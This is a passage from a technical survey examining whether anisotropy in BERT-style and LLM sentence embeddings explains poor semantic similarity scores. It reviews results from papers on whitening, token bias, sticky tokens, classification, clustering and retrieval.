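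Stankevičius and Lukoševičius built nearly this encoder. They gave each token in BERT's vocabulary a random vector and averaged the vectors in each sentence. The token vectors contain no information about meaning and already point evenly in all directions, so the sentence averages are uneven only because some words are much more common than others. With suitable token weights and post-processing, the random vectors came close to BERT-derived embeddings on STS, and whitening fitted to Wikipedia text worked well on them. The improvement must come from giving common words less influence, since there was no other fault to correct.

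Their experiments with BERT allow a rough estimate of the overlap. They prompted BERT to compress each sentence into three masked words and averaged the score over eight similarity tests. One correction weighted tokens by inverse document frequency, which is higher for words that occur in fewer texts. The other replaced each coordinate with its rank among all the sentences, rescaled to a uniform distribution.

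| Correction | STS average |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3 |
| Ranks | 67.3 |
| Token weights | 69.2 |
| Both | 71.6 |

Ranks added 5.0 points on their own but only 2.4 after the tokens had been weighted, so about half of the post-processing gain overlaps with the gain from reweighting. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius suggest another reason, that such improvements may saturate. The two explanations are hard to separate with four scores.

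The rank method equalises the variance of each coordinate but doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates, so it leaves the embeddings less isotropic than whitening does. Yet it gave the best STS scores of all the post-processing methods they applied to plain averages of token vectors. If the ranks run from 0 to 1, as is the default in scikit-learn, the library they used for other steps, every coordinate averages 0.5. The method would then have left a large common offset in place, giving random sentences an average cosine of about 0.75.

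BERT-flow has a similar side effect. Li and colleagues compared cosines on the STS Benchmark with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. Human ratings correlate with edit distance at −25, on a scale where −100 is a perfect inverse relation. Untreated BERT's cosines correlate at −50, so they depend too much on shared wording. BERT-flow brings the correlation to −28. This fits the idea that post-processing reduces the influence of common words, although any method that brings cosines closer to human ratings would tend to weaken this correlation.

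Post-processing could also understate the value of spreading, because a transformation fitted once to a whole collection can't adjust individual neighbourhoods as training can. The recovered half may therefore be more or less than what isotropy contributes. Still, it agrees with a result from training. When Xu and colleagues removed most of the dropout noise from SimCSE's positive pairs, so that the model mainly pushed sentences apart, BERT-base averaged 65.55. Flow and whitening come within a point of that by different means. Perhaps all three methods correct the same fault in BERT's embeddings, and correcting it can yield no more than about 66 without information about which sentences belong together.

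### Large models: prompts and preferences

For large language models, the extraction method can matter much more than the embedding's isotropy. *SemPA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of embedding from Llama 2 and Llama 3 and measured their isotropy. The simplest averages the token vectors. The second uses PromptEOL, a template that prompts the model to express the sentence in one word, and takes the last token's vector. Neither involves training.

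SemPA, their own method, fine-tunes the model on NLI data with direct preference optimisation. Given a premise and an instruction to reword it, the model learns to assign a higher probability to the entailment than to the contradiction, relative to the probabilities it assigned before training. The embedding again comes from PromptEOL, and the loss never compares two embeddings.

| Model and embedding | STS average | Uniformity | Isotropy score |
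|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, token average | 46.71 | −0.76 | 0.428 |
| Llama 2 7B, PromptEOL | 70.03 | −1.01 | 0.417 |
| Llama 2 7B, SemPA | 77.69 | −1.91 | 0.488 |
| Llama 3 8B, token average | 48.19 | −0.81 | 0.413 |
| Llama 3 8B, PromptEOL | 71.90 | −1.33 | 0.445 |
| Llama 3 8B, SemPA | 78.10 | −2.33 | 0.531 |

Chen and colleagues calculate the isotropy score by summing $e^{c\cdot v}$ over all embeddings $v$ for each principal direction $c$, then dividing the smallest sum by the largest, so a perfectly even spread scores 1. This score is different from IsoScore. If the embeddings have length 1 and their mean has length $r$, the score is approximately $e^{-r}$. Estimating $r$ from the uniformity values reproduces all six scores to within about 0.02. Both columns therefore mostly measure the common offset, and neither shows how evenly the remaining variance is spread.

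On Llama 2, switching from the token average to the prompt raised the STS score by 23 points, while uniformity improved only slightly and the isotropy score fell. The uniformity values imply that the average cosine was at most 0.81 before the switch and 0.75 after it. SemPA then lowered this upper bound to 0.52 but added only 8 points to the STS score. Llama 3 gained 24 points from the prompt and 6 from SemPA. Token Prepending, which inserts each layer's sentence embedding into the input of the next layer, reached 77.19 on Llama 2 without any training, nearly matching SemPA.

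Chen and colleagues attribute SemPA's improvement partly to the better spread of its embeddings. Their measurements can't establish this, because the training also taught the model which rewordings preserve meaning. Chen and colleagues also prove that preference optimisation has the same mathematical form as a contrastive loss with a single negative, so SemPA still involves contrast. But it contrasts the probabilities of two sentences, and nothing in the loss rewards a lower cosine between unrelated sentences. The embeddings spread out anyway, which suggests that a wider spread can result from learning to distinguish meanings.

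## Cases where isotropy and similarity scores come apart

Two papers from 2022 found several cases where more isotropic embeddings had lower STS scores, which is evidence against the narrow cone being the main reason for BERT's low scores. Both papers attribute the low scores to token bias, which is information in the token vectors unrelated to meaning, such as how common a word is or whether it has a capital letter. Token bias can also make embeddings anisotropic, which would explain why anisotropy and low scores so often occur together.

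### Before and after BERT's layers

BERT looks up a static vector for each token, and its layers then turn these vectors into contextual ones. *PromptBERT* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) compares sentence embeddings made by averaging the static vectors with those made by averaging the last layer's output. For each kind, it reports the average cosine on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and the average score on the seven STS tests. Uncased BERT lowercases all text, while cased BERT and RoBERTa keep the capitals.

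| Model | Vectors averaged | Average cosine | STS average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, uncased | Static | 0.825 | 56.02 |
| BERT-base, uncased | Last layer | 0.487 | 52.57 |
| BERT-base, cased | Static | 0.576 | 56.65 |
| BERT-base, cased | Last layer | 0.751 | 56.93 |
| RoBERTa-base | Static | 0.569 | 55.88 |
| RoBERTa-base | Last layer | 0.955 | 53.49 |

In uncased BERT, the layers spread the sentence embeddings out considerably, but the score fell by 3.5 points. In cased BERT, the embeddings became more anisotropic and the score rose slightly. Only RoBERTa fits the cone explanation. Across the six rows, the correlation between average cosine and score is 0.03, though six rows are too few to establish much.

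These comparisons show that the average cosine doesn't determine the score. It could still affect the score, because the layers change much more about the embeddings than their spread. The layers of uncased BERT could have raised the score by a few points by spreading the embeddings out, and lowered it by more through some other change.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that BERT's layers damage sentence embeddings, but another of their experiments shows that the layers still contain useful information. They placed each sentence in the template `This sentence: "…" means`, followed by a masked word, and used the masked word's last-layer vector as the embedding. With this method, uncased BERT averaged 67.85 without fine-tuning. The score depended heavily on the template's wording. On the STS Benchmark's development set, it was 39.34 when the mask directly followed the sentence and 73.44 with the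 full template.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the template's word vectors with trainable ones and trained them with a contrastive loss, keeping BERT's weights frozen. The average score rose to 73.59, less than 3 points below unsupervised SimCSE. Much of what contrastive training achieves therefore seems possible without changing the encoder, just by extracting the embedding differently. They didn't report the average cosine of the prompted embeddings, so it is unclear how much the embeddings also spread out.

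### Deleting the biased tokens

When Jiang and colleagues plotted the static vectors in two dimensions, tokens with similar surface properties lay close together. Frequent tokens formed a dense cluster, while rare ones were scattered. Subwords (pieces that continue a word, such as the "fu" in "tofu") were separate from tokens that begin a word. In the models that keep capitals, capitalised tokens had their own region.

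The researchers tested whether these biases lower the scores by leaving the affected tokens out of the static averages. Each row of the table includes the deletions from the rows above it and adds another.

| Tokens left out | BERT, uncased | BERT, cased | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.02 | 56.65 | 55.88 |
| 36 most frequent | 59.65 | 60.27 | 65.41 |
| Subwords | 62.20 | 64.83 | 64.89 |
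| Capitalised tokens | not applicable | 65.07 | 65.06 |
| Punctuation | 63.10 | 66.05 | 67.64 |

The total gains are about 7, 9 and 12 points. The paper lists the starting score of cased BERT as 56.65 in one table and 56.93 in another. The method uses no network layers, yet its final scores are close to the score of about 66 that flow and whitening achieve on uncased BERT. For RoBERTa, deleting only 36 tokens produced most of the improvement. The deleted tokens include "dog", "woman" and "playing", which suggests that the list reflects the STS sentences, many of which are photo captions. Some of the gain might therefore not carry over to other text.

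Jiang and colleagues didn't measure isotropy after the deletions, so their experiment doesn't show whether it changed when the scores rose. They argue that bias and anisotropy are unrelated because RoBERTa's static vectors are biased but almost isotropic. The average cosine between two tokens in its vocabulary is only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for cased BERT and 0.44 for uncased BERT.

However, these averages count every token in the vocabulary equally, whereas sentences repeat a small number of common tokens. Sentence embeddings made by averaging RoBERTa's static token embeddings have an average cosine of 0.57. If sentences were 25 tokens drawn evenly from the vocabulary, averaging would raise the cosine from 0.02 between tokens to only about 0.38 between sentences. The common tokens that most sentences share may well account for the rest. If so, deleting them would also make the sentence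 embeddings more isotropic. The same estimate for cased BERT is 0.81, well above the measured 0.58, so the spread of the vocabulary doesn't reliably predict the spread of sentences.

Another experiment looks at where the bias comes from. BERT uses the same table of vectors to embed its input tokens and to score candidates for a hidden word. As Li and colleagues argued, the vectors used for prediction have to reflect word frequency.

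Jiang and colleagues trained two BERT-like models for 125,000 steps, one with a shared table for input and output and one with separate tables. The separate input table was visibly less biased. Its static averages scored 49.41, compared with 45.68 for the shared table and 43.33 for the separate output table. This supports the idea that word prediction introduces the bias and that the bias lowers the scores, but the evidence is a single comparison between two models that both scored poorly.

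### Four encoders, layer by layer

*Is Anisotropy Really the Cause of BERT Embeddings not Being Semantic?* (Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno, 2022) measures isotropy and STS Benchmark scores at every layer of cased and uncased BERT-base and of unsupervised and supervised SimCSE. It measures isotropy as the average cosine similarity between 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. It presents most results as curves, so the sizes of the differences are approximate.

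Three comparisons contradict the cone explanation:

- In uncased BERT, the first-token vector was much more isotropic than the average of the token vectors, but its score was much lower.
- Cased BERT was about 50 percent more anisotropic than uncased BERT but scored clearly higher. The last-layer figures from *PromptBERT* agree.
- Supervised SimCSE had the highest score, although it was only slightly less anisotropic than uncased BERT and far more anisotropic than unsupervised SimCSE.

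The supervised SimCSE result matters most for contrastive training because it suggests that labels can improve the ranking of sentence pairs while leaving the embeddings less spread out than dropout pairs do. But Gao and colleagues trained SimCSE on the first-token vector, while Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno averaged the token vectors for all four models, so the embeddings they measured are not quite the ones the loss spread out.

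A cleaner comparison used the same encoder and sentences. Cased BERT scored much higher when the researchers lowercased the text first, but the average cosine hardly changed and, if anything, rose slightly. Capital letters had evidently distorted the similarities without changing the anisotropy much.

The layer-by-layer curves also show that contrastive training acts mainly in the upper layers. SimCSE's scores were very similar to BERT's in the lower layers and rose sharply only from about the ninth of the 12 layers. Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno infer that the pretrained network already contains the information about meaning, and that contrastive training mostly removes other information that keeps cosine similarity from reflecting it. The success of the trained template with frozen weights fits this account.

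They repeated the deletion experiment on contextual vectors and, unlike Jiang and colleagues, measured isotropy afterwards. BERT still processed the complete sentence, but the average excluded the output vectors of stopwords (very common words such as "the"), punctuation marks, subwords and BERT's special markers. In the lower layers, deletion generally improved both isotropy and the score. In BERT's upper layers, the score rose a lot while isotropy improved only a little.

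Deleting the tokens made almost no difference in SimCSE's upper layers. This agrees with the finding that contrastive training already reduces the weight of uninformative words. But Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno point out that attention may have passed the deleted tokens' information to the other tokens before the deletion.

Deleting subwords slightly lowered the scores of both models, whereas it had helped BERT's static averages. A static vector for "fu" contains little information about tofu, but after several layers of attention the same token can carry the meaning of the whole word. Subwords are therefore a doubtful source of bias in contextual embeddings. They were also more distinct from whole words in SimCSE than in BERT, yet SimCSE scored far higher.

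BERT still scored far below unsupervised SimCSE after all the suspect tokens were deleted. Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno interpret this as a sign of other, unidentified biases. Alternatively, training on positive pairs may improve the encoder in a way that deleting tokens cannot.

They conclude that token biases cause both the anisotropy and the low scores, and that the correlation between the two is spurious. The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. They tested only four encoders, all with BERT's architecture, and the first-token vector and the cased model differ from their counterparts in many ways besides isotropy. They also measured anisotropy only by average cosine, so they can't tell whether the more anisotropic encoders spread their variance more evenly around the mean.

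Chance can also affect comparisons between single models. When Jiang and colleagues trained unsupervised SimCSE with ten random seeds, its scores ranged from 73.50 to 76.64, with a mean of 75.42. Two pretrained models could easily differ by a few points for similar reasons.

### Whether a cone is harmless by itself

Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno claim that anisotropy does no harm to similarity rankings if it affects all tokens equally. Their reasoning is that moving every embedding into the same narrow cone leaves the relations between them intact. This is exactly true in one case. Suppose every embedding consists of a common offset of length $M$ and an individual part of length $r$ at right angles to it. If the individual parts of two sentences have a cosine of $c$, their embeddings have a cosine of

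$$\frac{M^2+r^2c}{M^2+r^2}$$

This value increases with $c$ for any offset length, so the pairs keep the same ranking and therefore the same STS score.

The order can change if the individual parts differ in length. With lengths $r_1$ and $r_2$, the cosine becomes

$$\frac{M^2+r_1r_2c}{\sqrt{(M^2+r_1^2)(M^2+r_2^2)}}$$

The table gives three examples with an offset of length 3.

| Lengths of the individual parts | Their cosine | Cosine of the embeddings |
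|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.89 |

The offset completely reverses the order. The sentences in the top row are the least alike, but they have the highest cosine because their individual parts are short, which leaves them closest to the offset. The sentences in the bottom row have the lowest cosine, even though they differ from the mean in exactly the same direction.

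Sentence length alone can produce such differences, because averaging cancels more of the tokens' individual differences in a long sentence than in a short one. Suppose the offset has length 1 and each token adds an independent deviation of length 2. The averaged deviation then has a length of about 0.89 for a five-token sentence and 0.45 for a 20-token sentence. If two related five-token sentences have averaged deviations with a cosine of 0.5, their total cosine is 0.78, which is lower than the 0.83 for two unrelated 20-token sentences.

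A cone can therefore harm the ranking even if no token is biased, so the claim is too strong as stated. Subtracting the mean would repair this harm, which makes its size easy to test. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) tested corrections on MMTEB, a large multilingual benchmark of embedding tasks. Correcting only the mean direction produced small but reliable gains in models with a long mean vector, while full whitening made every tested model worse.

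Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test in *PromptBERT*. They fed BERT the template without a sentence and subtracted the resulting vector from each prompted embedding. This vector depends on the sentence only through its length, so the subtraction removed a nearly constant offset. The average STS score fell from 67.85 to 67.43. We can't tell how much of the embeddings' common offset was removed, but the part that was removed had not been lowering the scores.

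Some encoders also work well despite having a larger offset than BERT, which shows up as a higher average cosine between embeddings. Parupudi measured an average cosine of 0.696 for E5-large, a contrastively trained encoder, and 0.549 for BERT-base. Yet E5-large's variance was more evenly spread, with an IsoScore of 0.118 compared with BERT's 0.064. He places E5-large among the ten encoders with no dominant dimension, whose mean correlation with human ratings on the STS Benchmark was 0.857. The mean was 0.479 for the nine encoders with a dominant dimension, which include BERT. The groups also differ in training and size, so the dominant dimension may not explain the whole gap.

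### One cause for both problems

Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno argue that if anisotropy is only a side effect of bias, correcting it should bring no substantial improvement. But flow and whitening add roughly 10 points to uncased BERT's pooled STS average. *PromptBERT*, one of the two papers they cite as empirical proof of their prediction, reprints the scores that show this gain.

*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) tested three isotropy corrections while fine-tuning models for language understanding, translation and summarisation, and none helped consistently. These models have trained output layers, which can learn to ignore an offset or an unhelpful direction. The language-understanding tasks include the STS Benchmark, but there the model takes both sentences together as input and predicts the rating without comparing two embeddings by cosine,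 so the results don't show whether the corrections improve cosine similarity scores.

In translation, two of the corrections, a penalty on cosines and a flow model, also barely changed isotropy, which stayed at about 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The third correction flattened the singular spectrum of the output vectors and raised the isotropy score to 1.00, but it lowered translation quality from 26.15 to 22.94 for English to Romanian and from 22.81 to 16.27 for German to English. Ding and colleagues therefore showed that forcing isotropy during training can do damage, but they did not rule out that post-processing can improve cosine comparisons.

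A common cause can reconcile the post-processing results with the counterexamples. Suppose frequent words push every sentence embedding in one direction, by 1 unit in half the sentences and by 3 units in the rest. Each embedding also has a component of length 1 that represents meaning, perpendicular to that direction and spread evenly over 99 dimensions. The frequent words then cause two problems. Their average push of 2 units gives all embeddings a common offset, and the variation around that average makes sentences with similar amounts of frequent words look similar, whatever their meanings.

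The table compares a related pair of sentences, whose meaning parts have a cosine of 0.8, with an unrelated pair, whose meaning parts have a cosine of 0. The related sentences contain different amounts of frequent words, and both unrelated sentences contain the larger of those two amounts.

| Treatment | Related pair | Unrelated pair | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
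| Mean subtracted | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Frequent words' push removed | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Whitened | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0 |

All three treatments reduce the average cosine to 0, but subtracting the mean leaves the pairs in the wrong order. Whitening corrects the order because it gives the frequency direction the same weight as each of the other 99 dimensions. Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno's prediction therefore holds for a correction that only spreads the embeddings out of their narrow cone, but not for one that also shrinks the biased directions, as flow and whitening probably do.

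In this example, a more anisotropic encoder can also score higher. Adding a long constant vector to the embeddings in the third row would raise their average cosine close to 1 but keep the order correct. Cased BERT might differ from uncased BERT in this way, though nobody has measured the size of the offset and the strength of the biases separately in the two models.

Several studies support the link between dominant directions and frequency. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) found that BERT's cosines can overestimate or underestimate the similarity of two words relative to human judgements, depending on how often the words occur in the training data. Frequency can therefore change how word pairs rank by similarity, which a constant offset can't explain.

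*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) clusters embeddings and removes the dominant directions within each cluster. These directions partly encode word frequency. For BERT on the STS Benchmark, removing them raised an isotropy score from about 0.0001 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect, and plots of the embeddings showed less frequency bias. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found that increasing isotropy in multilingual BERT both improved STS scores and reduced frequency bias. A common cause would produce such joint improvements, but these results can't show whether higher isotropy or lower frequency bias raised the scores.

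In 2026, Parupudi removed the ten principal directions with the most variance from the embeddings of 19 encoders. On the nine encoders with a dominant dimension, the mean correlation between cosine and the human labels, over seven datasets, rose from 0.324 to 0.417. The removal also eliminated 87 percent of the best alternative similarity measure's advantage over cosine, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10 percent. But on the other ten encoders, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information.

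The control with random directions shows that specific directions interfere with cosine, but not whether this is due to their large variance or to what they encode. Parupudi acknowledges that removing a direction also removes any information in it. In his results for the 19 encoders, the advantage of other measures over cosine had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest dimension, but only 0.69 with average cosine. Uneven variance across dimensions therefore seems a better warning sign than a high average cosine.

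Applying whitening after removing the token biases could test whether those biases are the common cause. If they explain everything, whitening should bring no further gain. Any remaining gain could come from biases that the removal missed or from isotropy itself.

### Token biases that survive training

Contrastive training reduces token biases but doesn't eliminate them. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) embedded each vocabulary token as a one-token text in 40 trained embedding models. The average cosine between these texts was above 0 in every model, ranging from 0.19 for all-mpnet-base-v2 to 0.88 for supervised SimCSE based on RoBERTa-base. The BERT-base version had a lower average, 0.59, but it also scores slightly lower on STS, at 81.57 compared with 82.52 for the RoBERTa-base version. Single tokens are unusual inputs, though, and sentence embeddings may be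 spread differently.

The paper is mainly about "sticky" tokens. Inserting such a token several times into a sentence moves its cosine with other sentences towards the average cosine of the vocabulary, whatever the sentences mean. The researchers found 868 sticky tokens across the 40 models. About 22 percent contain characters outside the standard English alphabet, and 7 percent are special markers.

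Inserting sticky tokens lowered Sentence-T5-base's score on a medical search test from 28.64 to 13.65, while ordinary tokens lowered it only to 28.48. For the BERT-base version of SimCSE, sticky tokens lowered the score from 13.49 to 8.84.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that anisotropy makes sticky tokens possible because these tokens can move a sentence's embedding toward the model's dominant shared direction. Their results suggest that anisotropy alone is not enough for sticky tokens to do harm. E5-base has an average cosine of 0.74, higher than SimCSE's 0.59, but its score on the same test hardly changed, from 37.09 to 37.01. The harm seems to depend on how strongly a model responds to particular tokens, which the average cosine doesn't measure.

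## How the value of isotropy depends on the task

Nearly all the scores so far come from STS, which ranks sentence pairs by their raw cosines. Search engines also rank by cosine, but a trained classifier learns a separate weight for each direction, and clustering needs texts on the same topic to lie close together. A common offset or a dominant direction can therefore hurt performance on one task without affecting another.

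### Classification

A linear classifier gives an embedding $x$ the score $w\cdot x+b$ for each class, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. An offset $m$ shared by all embeddings changes the score by $w\cdot m$, which $b$ can cancel. If a direction has too much variance, a smaller weight can compensate. More generally, let $\mu$ be the mean embedding and $A$ any invertible matrix, including the one that whitens the embeddings. A classifier on $A(x-\mu)$ with weights $A^{-\top}w$ and constant $b+w\cdot\mu$ gives the same scores as the original. Isotropy therefore matters only through the training procedure, which usually penalises large weights and so makes low-variance directions harder to use.

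The classifier depends little on the raw geometry. In untuned BERT, the first-token vector does far worse on STS than the average of the token vectors, but classifiers trained on the two reach almost the same average accuracy, 84.66 and 84.94 percent. Contrastive training makes a similarly small difference to accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on frozen BERT-base embeddings for each of the seven usual tasks.

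| Task | Averaged BERT | Unsupervised SimCSE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (MR) | 78.66 | 81.18 | +2.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST) | 84.40 | 85.50 | +1.1 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 86.25 | 86.46 | +0.2 |
| Subjective or objective | 94.37 | 94.45 | +0.1 |
| Polarity of opinions | 88.66 | 88.88 | +0.2 |
| Type of question | 92.80 | 89.80 | −3.0 |
| Paraphrase or not | 69.54 | 74.43 | +4.9 |
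| Average | 84.94 | 85.81 | +0.9 |

On STS, the same training added about 20 points. Accuracy and correlation are different units, but the STS gain is also larger as a share of the possible improvement. SimCSE removed about 6 percent of the classification errors and closed about 45 percent of the gap to a perfect STS correlation. Of the seven tasks in the table, paraphrase detection gained the most, and it is the only one that compares two sentences.

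SimCSE also reports that flow and whitening both lowered accuracy on these tasks, and concludes that good uniformity doesn't lead to better embeddings for classification. A likely reason is that whitening makes minor, noisy directions as easy to use as the main ones, so the classifier overfits more.

In another of their experiments, adding BERT's word-prediction objective to the contrastive loss improved results on classification but worsened them on semantic similarity. Average classification accuracy rose from 85.81 to 86.64 percent for unsupervised SimCSE, while the STS Benchmark score for supervised SimCSE fell from 86.2 to 85.7 at best.

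### Whether isotropy conflicts with classes

The argument so far is that classifiers don't need isotropy. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) go further in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, arguing that isotropy is incompatible with both clusters and linear classification.

They measure clusters with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is highest when distances within groups are small and distances between groups are large. For isotropy they use IsoScore, which increases with the cosine between the list of variances $\lambda$ and a list of ones:

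$$\cos(\mathbf{1},\lambda)=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

The numerator is the total variance, which is proportional to the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of points. Mickus and colleagues infer that maximum isotropy requires all distances to be as large as possible, including those within a group. A high silhouette score requires small distances within a group, so the two goals conflict unless every point has its own label.

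The inference leaves out the denominator of the silhouette score, which the paper acknowledges among its limitations. This matters because the numerator alone measures the size of the cloud, and IsoScore doesn't depend on size. Four tight groups at the corners of a square are a counterexample to the general claim. The variance is equal in both directions, so the IsoScore is 1, and if each group shrinks to a point, the silhouette score is also 1.

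Tight clusters do rule out isotropy when there are far fewer classes than dimensions, as there nearly always are. If $K$ classes each shrink to a point, the points span at most $K-1$ dimensions, so the IsoScore can't exceed $(K-2)/(n-1)$. This limit is 0 for two classes and 0.03 for 12 classes in 384 dimensions.

For classifiers, Mickus and colleagues start from the identity

$$x\cdot c=\tfrac12\big(\|x\|^2+\|c\|^2-\|x-c\|^2\big)$$

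where $c$ is the weight vector of a class. To raise the score of the correct class, training can bring the embedding closer to that class's vector. To lower the other scores, it can move the embedding away from the other vectors. They conclude that at the optimum each class collapses to a single point, though they give no formal proof.

But a classifier can be accurate long before any collapse, so good classification requires neither tight clusters nor low isotropy. Suppose two classes in 384 dimensions follow normal distributions with variance 1 in every direction, and their centres are 6 units apart. A linear classifier gets 99.9 percent of cases right, yet the two classes together have an IsoScore of 0.83. Their silhouette score is only about 0.02, because the distance between the centres is small compared with the typical distance between two points of the same class.

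To test the argument, Mickus and colleagues trained existing embeddings directly, together with a linear classifier, for 1,000 steps on four datasets covering sentiment, inference and two kinds of word labels. Silhouette scores rose and IsoScores fell throughout, with linear correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Three sentence encoders showed the same pattern on eight further tasks.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare successive steps of the same training run. Any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions would give similar values. The experiment confirms that prolonged training on class labels makes embeddings cluster and lose isotropy. It can't show that isotropic embeddings classify new texts worse, because there was no held-out data. Mickus and colleagues say that encouraging isotropy might be a reasonable way to prevent overfitting.

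Mickus and colleagues are more tentative about similarity tasks, and say they have no thorough theoretical explanation for why isotropy helps with them. They suggest that clusters are a disadvantage when a task needs graded rankings, because cosines jump between high values within a cluster and low values outside it. This agrees with the conjecture that contrastive training should stop pushing partners and negatives apart once they are clearly separated.

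### Training for less isotropy

In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) tested whether changing isotropy during fine-tuning affects performance. They added a term to the loss that raises or lowers a version of IsoScore. The ordinary IsoScore is too low when a batch contains fewer vectors than dimensions, so they combined each batch's covariance with one estimated from 250,000 token vectors.

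In one study, researchers fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language-understanding tasks, with five random seeds each. Performance tended to fall when they raised isotropy and improve when they lowered it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the runs with less isotropy scored higher in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, lower in five and the same in one. But the average gain was only about 0.35 points, and the largest was 1.2. The method also had two extra settings to tune, and the extra tuning alone could account for part of the gain.

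For comparison, Rudman and Eickhoff tried a penalty on the average cosine. The penalty shifted the mean of the vectors but left the last layer's IsoScore below 0.01 in all three models, and Meyer and Buys later found much the same in larger models. The penalty also lowered ALBERT's accuracy on a small inference dataset from 71.3 to 66.0 percent.

The penalties acted on token vectors. As in the experiments by Ding and colleagues, the models predicted STS ratings through a trained output layer instead of comparing embeddings by cosine. The results therefore don't apply to search or similarity scoring, but they suggest that isotropy does little to help fine-tuned classifiers and may hurt them slightly. Rudman and Eickhoff add that fine-tuning forces a finished model to change rapidly, and that encouraging isotropy from the start of pretraining might have a different effect.

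### Clustering

The k-means clustering algorithm assigns each text to the nearest of several centres and then moves each centre to the mean of its texts. An offset shared by all the texts can't affect the result, because it leaves all distances unchanged. Uneven variance can affect it, because the directions with the most variance contribute most to the distances. This effect helps if those directions separate the topics.

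*Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (Ait-Saada and Nadif, 2023) gives an example in which the least isotropic embeddings cluster best. The original embeddings had an isotropy score of 0.5 and a clustering score of 0.2. One transformation raised isotropy to 0.88 and the clustering score to 0.58. Another lowered isotropy to 0.13 but raised the clustering score even more, to 0.73.

Their main experiment used BERT and RoBERTa on five collections of between 2,225 and 12,000 documents, with 3 to 14 topics each. They took either the last layer or the average of all layers and compared the original embeddings with three versions reduced to ten dimensions:

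- PCA, which keeps the ten strongest principal directions, lowered isotropy but clustered about as well as the original embeddings.
- Whitened PCA, which also equalises those directions, gave by far the highest isotropy and improved clustering.
- UMAP, which links each document to its nearest neighbours and arranges the documents to preserve those links, usually lowered isotropy but clustered best.

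Averaging all layers also gave better clusters than using the last layer, even though the averaged embeddings were less isotropic. Across all 80 combinations, the correlations between isotropy and clustering quality ranged from −0.15 to 0.07. They were no higher with a version of k-means that uses cosines, which Ait-Saada and Nadif had expected anisotropy to harm most.

However, two of their three isotropy measures are sensitive to the common offset by construction, and the third is derived from the same sums as one of them. Since the offset doesn't affect ordinary k-means, we would expect a weak correlation. The experiment provides less evidence about uneven variance, which they didn't measure separately. Pooling the five collections could also hide a relationship within each one, because some collections are easier to cluster than others. The UMAP results are stronger evidence, since they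 show that embeddings can become less isotropic and form better clusters at the same time.

Embeddings can have a moderate average cosine similarity overall and still form dense groups. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026) embedded 2,168 invoices from 12 accounting categories with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small contrastively trained encoder. The average cosine was 0.28 overall, but 0.71 within the 59 clusters that k-means found and 0.27 between them. The clusters mostly matched the invoices' vendors, and matched the accounting categories less closely.

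Ceccherini and colleagues then subtracted each cluster's mean from its members. The average cosine within clusters dropped to −0.015, and they concluded that the space is anisotropic overall but made up of almost perfectly isotropic clusters. The measurement doesn't show that the clusters are isotropic, because subtracting the mean brings the average cosine close to 0 even for a long, thin cluster. Showing that would require comparing the variance in different directions within each cluster.

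Another part of the study is more informative because it amounts to adding an offset on purpose. The researchers inserted the same field labels, such as "Vendor Name" and "Price", into every invoice. This raised the average cosine from 0.28 to 0.50 but only slightly reduced the number of principal directions needed to explain 80 percent of the variance, from 61 to 57. Classification with a frozen encoder was best without the labels, but after fine-tuning the two versions performed about equally well.

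Fine-tuning also made up for much larger differences in geometry. DeBERTa, a pretrained encoder without contrastive training, started with an average cosine of 0.93, and only seven directions explained 80 percent of the variance. Its best accuracy was 0.950, close to MiniLM's 0.961. However, DeBERTa needed about 174 invoices from a new client to reach an F1 score of 0.9, compared with 100 for MiniLM. Its lower isotropy may have contributed to this, but the two encoders also differ in size and training.

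### Retrieval

In retrieval, the correct text has to score higher than every wrong one in the collection, so even a few wrong texts with misleadingly high cosines can spoil the result. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* tests retrieval on biblical quotations and allusions in Augustine's *De Trinitate*. For each of 1,189 sentences, the encoder has to find, among 37,227 verses of the Latin Bible, the one Augustine used.

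The study adapted LaBerta, a pretrained Latin encoder, in two ways. One was contrastive training with dropout pairs on the sentences of *De Trinitate*, without any information about the verses. The other was training on about 184,000 sentences by early Christian writers with TSDAE, a denoising objective that reconstructs a damaged sentence from its embedding. The cosines of true pairs in the table follow from the published alignment values.

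| | LaBerta | Contrastive | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, random pairs | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Average cosine, true pairs | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Uniformity | −2.08 | −2.89 | −1.28 |
| Margin of true pairs | 3.1 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Correct verse ranked first | 42% | 61% | 40% |
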